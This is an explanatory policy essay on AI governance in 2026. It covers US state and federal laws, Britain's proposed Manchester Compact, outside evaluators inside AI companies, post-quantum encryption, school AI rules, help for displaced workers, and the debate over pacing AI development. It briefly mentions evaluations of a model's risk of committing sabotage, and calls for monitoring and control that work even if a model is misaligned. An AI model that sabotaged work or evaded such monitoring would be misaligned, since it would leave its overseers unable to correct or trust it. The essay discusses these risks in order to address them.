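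New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 18 months after it first passed. The changes brought it closer to California's SB 53, but companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows.

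New York has been preparing for its RAISE Act to take effect. Large developers can already register online, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new office will oversee the companies, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a similar law, which includes independent audits, takes effect in Illinois at the same time. When the EU was this close to its own deadline, its standards and some of its enforcement authorities were not ready, though it has many thousands of products to regulate, compared with a handful of companies in New York.

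### Washington and London

The US federal government has no comparable law, mainly because politicians disagree about who should regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. In March, the White House asked Congress to override such laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would hold back American companies, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

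In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the most detailed compromise so far, a 269-page draft described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, it would stop states from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would need an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft is stricter on paper than California's law, but Congress hasn't passed it.

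In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is now rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The revised bill would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte, the bill's co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes. The new Congress doesn't meet until January, and the president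 can veto what it passes.

Britain has put an international agreement ahead of its own legislation. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants these principles to come before a British AI bill, although in September a parliamentary committee had called for a bill.

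There is a reasonable case for this order, because the leading companies are mostly American and might release their products elsewhere first if they considered a British law too strict. But the G20 includes the United States and China, and one reluctant member can delay or weaken an agreement. Britain got 28 countries and the EU to sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a single summit in November 2023, partly because the declaration imposed no obligations. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and British companies and the public have been waiting for them for more than two years.

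### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Companies have given outsiders access that no US law yet in force requires. In early 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage (METR, 2026). METR was mostly judging Anthropic's own argument. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

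METR's evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, the design of Anthropic's models. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the team separate, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

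Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. OpenAI writes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

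Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right because, unlike banks, AI companies choose their evaluators, and METR can only criticise a company, while a bank regulator can order changes. METR can, however, publish its findings, while US bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Reuters reported that both companies had earlier sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish.

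METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is progressing is an early example of what such access can achieve, although readers have to take much of it on trust because of the redactions. A company could also decide to end the access. Illinois's audit requirement will be harder to withdraw, but an audit of whether a company follows its own plan may reveal less than six people inside the company would.

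### Encryption: a replacement that was ready early

Institutions have done better with encryption because they started long before there was an emergency. When a browser connects to a bank, it uses public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key with the bank's computer and to check that the website is genuine. The usual methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two prime factors of a huge number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems quickly.

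In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements for encryption methods that a quantum computer might one day break, although nobody had built a computer that could do so. Researchers spent years trying to break the candidates, and NIST published the first three standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024.

The post-quantum standards are now urgently needed for a different reason. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing their models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the companies see no immediate threat to the public, and that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses because they use different mathematics. The companies told the US government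 first. They haven't published their methods or said when they made the discoveries, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

Governments had already begun to respond. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to switch faster, calling the recent discoveries a "significant threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms now in use, according to a December report in The Record. The British agency didn't see an immediate threat.

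If NIST had started only when the companies announced their findings, and had taken just as long, the replacements would have been ready in 2034 or 2035. The preparation worked partly by luck, because cryptographers had been preparing for quantum computers, not for AI that is good at mathematics. But NIST also deliberately looked for problems unrelated to the old ones, which is a sensible precaution against any new way of solving the old ones.

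Installing the replacements is now the main task, and progress depends on who has to do it. Browser makers and large internet companies can change how two computers agree on a key by updating their software, without users having to do anything. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, reported that most of the human web traffic it saw already used post-quantum key agreement. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, are much further behind. At the time of Cloudflare's report, the organisations that certify websites weren't yet issuing post-quantum certificates to the public.

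Old equipment is even harder to switch, because a bank or electricity company first has to find every system that uses the old methods, including card terminals and industrial controllers that weren't designed to be updated. The US government's target for moving most of its systems was 2035, and in 2024 it estimated the cost at $7.1 billion, excluding national security systems. Britain had told organisations to plan the change by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have now brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that the official dates are too late for important systems. But AI companies have newer software and more engineers than most organisations, so their date is weak evidence of how fast a hospital can move.

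These delays are mostly procedural, since the replacement exists and faces little political opposition. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed the NSA's advice within a day. Withholding details of the weaknesses makes an attack less likely, but it also makes it harder for a company to know which of its systems to replace first.

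The new standards may eventually need replacing too. On 2 December Anthropic released papers describing an algorithm that solves some of the mathematical problems that two of them rely on faster than earlier methods, but only on a quantum computer and only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but it has less long-term confidence in the kind of mathematics they share. NIST had already allowed for this possibility by basing its third standard on different mathematics and, in 2025, choosing a backup method for key agreement. Organisations would be better prepared if they updated their systems in a way that made the next replacement easier.

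### Schools are deciding before the evidence is in

School districts can act much faster than legislatures. In September 2026, the two largest US districts restricted generative AI, according to Education Week. New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using it, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. New York had blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, then dropped that policy four months later.

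The districts had little evidence to guide them. In November, Education Week reported that a Stanford University review of 1,686 papers about AI in education found only 52 that could test cause and effect. In general, students learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

A trial in a Turkish high school shows why it matters how students use AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or neither while they practised mathematics. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those with neither, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice and about as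 well on the exam as those with neither. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both versions were working well.

Results can also be good. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank paper, describes a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided students using a chatbot. Students who got a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. However, the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional teaching.

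On this evidence, restricting AI for young children is a defensible precaution, but a ban covering every student also blocks the uses most likely to help. Such a ban can't stop teenagers from using a chatbot at home, where nobody makes sure it gives hints instead of answers. Nobody has shown that either district's policy improves learning. The districts could find out at little cost by first lifting the restrictions in some randomly chosen schools, then comparing how well students there and at the other schools do on exams taken without AI.

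Missing evidence is the main obstacle here, and the pace of AI makes it worse. If a trial lasts a school year and takes another year to analyze and publish, its results describe models that are two years old. Studies will stay useful longer if they compare ways of using AI, such as giving students hints or giving them finished answers, because that difference is likely to matter with newer models too.

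### Help for workers who lose their jobs

Governments have decades of evidence on helping displaced workers, nearly all of it from before modern AI. Retraining, the policy economists liked best in Karger and colleagues' survey, has a mixed record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017) describes a large US trial in which researchers randomly assigned people at job centres to different levels of help. Counselling and job-search help from staff raised earnings, but offering money for training as well didn't raise them further within the study's 30 months.

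Thirty months may be too short, because people earn little while they are training. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman followed people who had lost jobs to foreign competition and applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so it was partly chance which of several similar workers got help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. One plausible reason is that the new skills lost value, which could happen sooner with AI.

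Training for particular jobs that employers need to fill has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found earnings gains of more than a tenth. The programmes screened applicants carefully and mostly served people on low wages, so a 50-year-old accountant might gain less. The approach also requires someone to predict which jobs will still need people in a few years.

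Unemployment insurance has a different purpose, which is to let people keep paying their bills. Jonathan Gruber estimated in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1997) that, without it, Americans who lost their jobs would have cut their spending on food by about 22 percent, roughly three times as much as they actually did. People with higher benefits take longer to find work, but in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity* (2008) Raj Chetty attributes about 60 percent of the delay to people having enough cash to keep looking, rather than to a weaker incentive to work. Even if the economists who expected more generous benefits to have no effect on growth are right, that may not be much of an argument against the benefits.

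Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job after losing their old one. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, displaced workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in their new job could get half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the programme's cost.

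This is unusually strong evidence for a policy, but Congress still let the programme's authorisation lapse, and since July 2022 the Labor Department has been unable to approve new groups of workers. That was a political failure, but the results might also be less favourable in a wave of AI job losses, because wage insurance helps people accept a lower-paid job only if such jobs exist.

Much of what governments have done so far about AI and jobs is gather information and pay for courses. In March 2025 New York began asking employers that announce large layoffs whether automation was a cause. California has published reports on preparing its own workforce for AI. The June draft in Congress would fund education in schools and universities and research on how AI affects jobs. Since July 2026 low-income Americans have been able to use federal grants for job training courses as short as eight weeks,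 although Congress didn't create this benefit specifically for AI. Singapore went further in April 2025, when it began paying people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work. That scheme isn't limited to AI either, which is one of its strengths because nobody has to prove why a job disappeared.

Officials running a programme only for people displaced by AI would have trouble deciding who qualifies. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials had to investigate whether imports had caused each group's job losses, and AI's role is harder to establish because employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. General benefits don't require officials to establish AI's role, but the systems that pay them may be slow to change. In the spring of 2020, Congress wanted to replace most of the wages that people lost in the pandemic, but many states' computers couldn't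 calculate individual amounts quickly enough. Congress instead added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, and some people received more than they had earned at work. States could test now whether their systems can handle a sudden rise in claims or a new benefit formula, without waiting for economists to agree on how many jobs AI will take.

These benefits would do little for young people who can't find a first job, the group with the clearest signs of harm so far. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and has no earlier wage for wage insurance to top up. Training and subsidised first jobs could reach them, but governments would have to design these programmes for graduates who already have the qualifications that employers used to want.

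## Should AI be slowed or society strengthened?

If AI develops faster than institutions can respond, governments and companies can slow it down, or they can make society better at coping with it. Most people in this debate want some of both but disagree about which to rely on. Others oppose any new limits on AI development.

### Pausing and pacing

In a pause, developers stop training more powerful models until they meet some condition. Pacing means they continue, but slowly enough for testing and safety work to keep up.

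The strictest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for an international ban for the foreseeable future. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a much narrower pause. A company would stop certain research whenever one of its models failed a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would then pause similar work. They could all resume once they had suitable safeguards.

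AI companies have discussed limiting the pace of AI development for years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much the most capable AI improves each year, and that tracking computing power and energy use might make the limit enforceable.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues for starting early because he thinks that without this groundwork, governments and companies won't be able to coordinate when they need to, or will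 have to use much worse methods.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September, writing that nobody is prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. According to *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* in The Indian Express, he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do what people would consider right.) He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, but he didn't call for an industry-wide slowdown.

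Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how AI goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability and they used that time to improve alignment.

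On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. They would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

- Companies must assess a model's risks before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it.
- A government agency or an approved outside group must test and audit models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
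- Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
- A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of ability must meet matching safety and security standards.

Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how he would find out in time if it couldn't. This is a serious gap, because slowing down only postpones the problem if nobody can control the system that eventually gets built.

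On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it could miss much of the recent progress, since reasoning models gained many of their abilities from later training that doesn't aim at predicting text.

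### What a 90-day wait would do

The proposed 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days per model, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose a company's research goes twice as fast with the old model as without AI, and three times as fast with the new one. Developing a successor takes six months with the new model. If the company has to use the old model for the first three months, development takes seven months.

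If AI contributes less to research, with speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.6 instead of 2 and 3, waiting under the same rule adds an even shorter delay of less than a week.

A 90-day wait would matter most if models could otherwise build their successors within weeks. It would limit this recursive self-improvement to about four models a year. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow 26 a year. During the wait, researchers can use the new model for safety and security work if they have found it safe to use internally.

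Amodei's wait would therefore limit the pace of AI development more than reduce it. If each wait added a month, it would take 12 generations of models to gain the extra year he wants, so most of that year would have to come from regulators blocking unsafe training or companies delaying it themselves. The rule would also need a careful definition of a "much more capable" model, or a company could avoid it by making many small improvements.

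### The case against new limits

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments but small ones can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, a $10 million compliance bill is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 percent for one that earns $50 million.

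Sacks is especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses use, but Amodei's principles would exempt them. Sacks's objection is stronger for start-ups that want to compete at the frontier. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US regulator that approved no new major airlines in 40 years. An agency that can block training runs would have similar power over who may compete. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by making each block expire unless the agency renews it.

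In August Sacks compared an earlier plan for testing models before release to a queue at the DMV, the US office that issues driving licences. He said approvals could take years and let China win, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days avoids an open-ended queue, and it restricts research rather than sales. But the agency could extend the wait, so understaffing might still cause the delays Sacks fears.

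Sacks also says that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. He is partly right. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. But OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

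If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, they would be competitors restricting their output, and Sacks has accused them of wanting to form a cartel. A law that sets the same rule for everyone avoids that problem but makes regulatory capture more likely. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Europe's new strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. Amodei wants to add regulation to existing liability law, which makes more sense for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

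Some critics suspect the companies' motives for other reasons. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI. But a policy that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so the company's motives are a reason to check the details of its proposal rather than reject it.

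The most sympathetic argument against slowing down is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei makes this argument himself. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a one-month delay would mean about 50,000 more deaths.

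If slowing AI by a month led to 50,000 deaths by delaying new treatments, it would save as many lives, on average, by reducing the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by about 1 in 160,000. Nobody can measure a risk that precisely, so this calculation can't settle whether to slow AI. It does show that the case for delay depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer. The delay may also lead to fewer than 50,000 deaths, because slow clinical trials could hold up new treatments even if AI designed them a month sooner.

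### Putting resilience first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that people who want to slow AI and people who expect it to solve everything both mistakenly ignore what happens outside AI companies. They announced their research organisation, STABL, in the November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In it, they accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive.

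Kapoor and colleagues' best argument is that capable models will be widely available whatever the leading companies do. People can remove the safety training from a model they have downloaded, so aligning models and restricting access won't be enough. Kapoor and colleagues want three further kinds of protection: monitoring and control that work even if a model is misaligned, stronger defences for likely targets such as power grids, and resilience, which limits the damage when those defences fail. They consider resilience the most neglected.

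They also want institutions to change so that people benefit from AI sooner. If AI designs drugs faster than trials can test them, they would ask which parts of the trial process could safely be sped up. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) largely agrees, but notes that organisations that redesign themselves quickly often remove controls they later wish they had kept. A regulator that shortened drug trials too much might not find out until patients had been harmed.

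People who favour pacing can reply that resilience takes time to build. Downloadable models are usually some months behind the best ones, and their developers learn partly from the leading developers. Slower progress on the best models would therefore probably delay the spread of dangerous abilities and give hospitals and power companies longer to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, so they disagree with Amodei more about what to prioritise than about whether slowing down can help.

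Some of the disagreement is about evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected, while METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Both findings can be true, because METR's result mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Someone who expects AI to remain weak at open-ended research has less reason to want a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

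Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, restricting strong models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave defenders with fewer tools. This is a good argument against a long ban, but a much weaker one against a short wait, which would sacrifice little when AI contributes little to research.

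### When a delay would help

A delay helps only if outsiders can tell it is happening, competitors don't cancel it out, and someone uses the time well.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts training one or using it for research. Embedded evaluators could check this, although Mowshowitz says companies promised them full employee-like access but haven't provided it. He also doubts that a law can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate.

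Competition is the hardest problem for a slowdown. Amodei says that the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could therefore use up much of its lead over an American competitor. If the US slowed down for the extra year or two that Amodei wants and China didn't, the US could lose its entire lead.

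To prevent this, Amodei wants stricter controls on exports of AI chips and better protection against the theft of models. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese companies that learn from American models. But this makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

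Anthropic has at least explained how it will use its own delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and is improving the security of its models. It says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Governments, schools and hospitals have no such plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time "to harden", but society would need far more than 90 days:

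| Process | Time | Number of 90-day periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | just under 1 |
| California's SB 53, from signature to taking effect | 3 months | 1 |
| The EU's Digital Omnibus, from proposal to taking effect | 8 months | about 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from first passing to taking effect | 18 months | 6 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT's release to the first power to fine | 3 years 8 months | 15 |
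| Post-quantum encryption, from the call for proposals to the first standards | nearly 8 years | about 30 |

Britain isn't in the table because it hasn't finished legislating. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that binding requirements would probably be necessary, according to The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*. More than twelve 90-day periods have passed since then, and Britain still has no AI bill.

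A 90-day wait would therefore mainly help people who are already able to act, such as evaluators with access to the model and engineers who can fix a known flaw. It is too short for a legislature to write a law or a hospital to replace its computers. The resilience camp argues that those institutions would have to start work before the wait begins.

### When adaptation would be enough

Society can manage without slowing AI if harms arrive gradually enough for people to learn from them, and if defenders can improve as fast as attackers.

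Recent cyberattacks are a warning about the first condition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. This is only one month of data, and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. But if the rise is real, an organisation that reviews its defences once a year would be too slow.

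Whether the second condition holds depends on the threat. In software, defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws, and can start before an attack if they get access to the model first. The replacement for weak encryption was ready before anyone announced an attack, though most organisations still have to install it. Biology is less favourable to defenders, because someone could release a pathogen in a day, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best.

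How companies slow down also affects how well people adapt. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defended gradual release because it gives people and governments time to understand each system and respond. If companies hold back their best models but keep using them internally, the public learns less and faces a larger jump in ability when a model is finally released. Amodei's wait partly avoids this problem because it limits internal use and doesn't by itself delay releases. However, Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

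### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would address competition between countries. Its four principles cover human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use, but none limits how fast AI is developed. They would mostly make it easier to see what companies are doing, which would be necessary before any later agreement on pacing could work.

Burnham bases his case on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said it was highly uncertain how AI would develop.

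The G20 leaders would sign the compact in Manchester on 27 or 28 November 2027, a year after Burnham proposed it. If the recent trend measured by METR continues, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold in that year, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before the year ends. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit.

Trump is another obstacle to an international agreement. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US government's own AI institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies. Still, Britain's institute plans to publish proposed technical standards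 before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and companies could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

### What makes sense under both fast and slow forecasts

Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right. Replacing old encryption, fixing software flaws and rehearsing for computer failures would protect hospitals and banks from ordinary criminals even if AI stopped improving, and would be much more valuable if AI improved quickly.

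Preparing to help displaced workers makes sense even if AI doesn't cause an economic boom. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, but he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, that it will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. In the United States, that is about 16 million jobs. Spread evenly over the decade, the losses would add 1.6 million layoffs a year to the roughly 20 million that already occur, an increase of about 8 percent. If they all came within two years, layoffs would rise by 40 percent. A benefits system that can handle a sudden rise in claims would be useful in both cases, and in an ordinary recession.

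If-then commitments let people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree on a rule in advance. A company or government specifies a dangerous ability and the protection that must be in place once a model has it. In the example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model could guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't easily get that help from it, and would delay the model if that protection wasn't ready.

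Such a rule imposes little burden if progress is slow, because no model reaches the threshold. If progress is fast, everyone already knows what has to happen. But it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research was a doubling of its pace, and the margin of error on METR's estimate of 1.9 included values above and below that. A better rule would start preparations at an earlier warning level and let an independent evaluator decide when a company has reached it.

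Better measurement would help everyone in this debate. Incident reports and evaluators inside companies would show whether AI is speeding up its own development, and records of attacks and job losses would show whether society is coping. The tools requested in the July letter would also be useful, because a government can develop a way to verify a slowdown without deciding to order one.

A long pause by one country is hard to defend whether AI progress is slow or fast. If it is slow, the country gives up benefits for little extra safety, and if it is fast, competitors probably continue. Waiting for proof of serious harm before preparing is just as hard to defend, because it works only if the slow forecasts are right.
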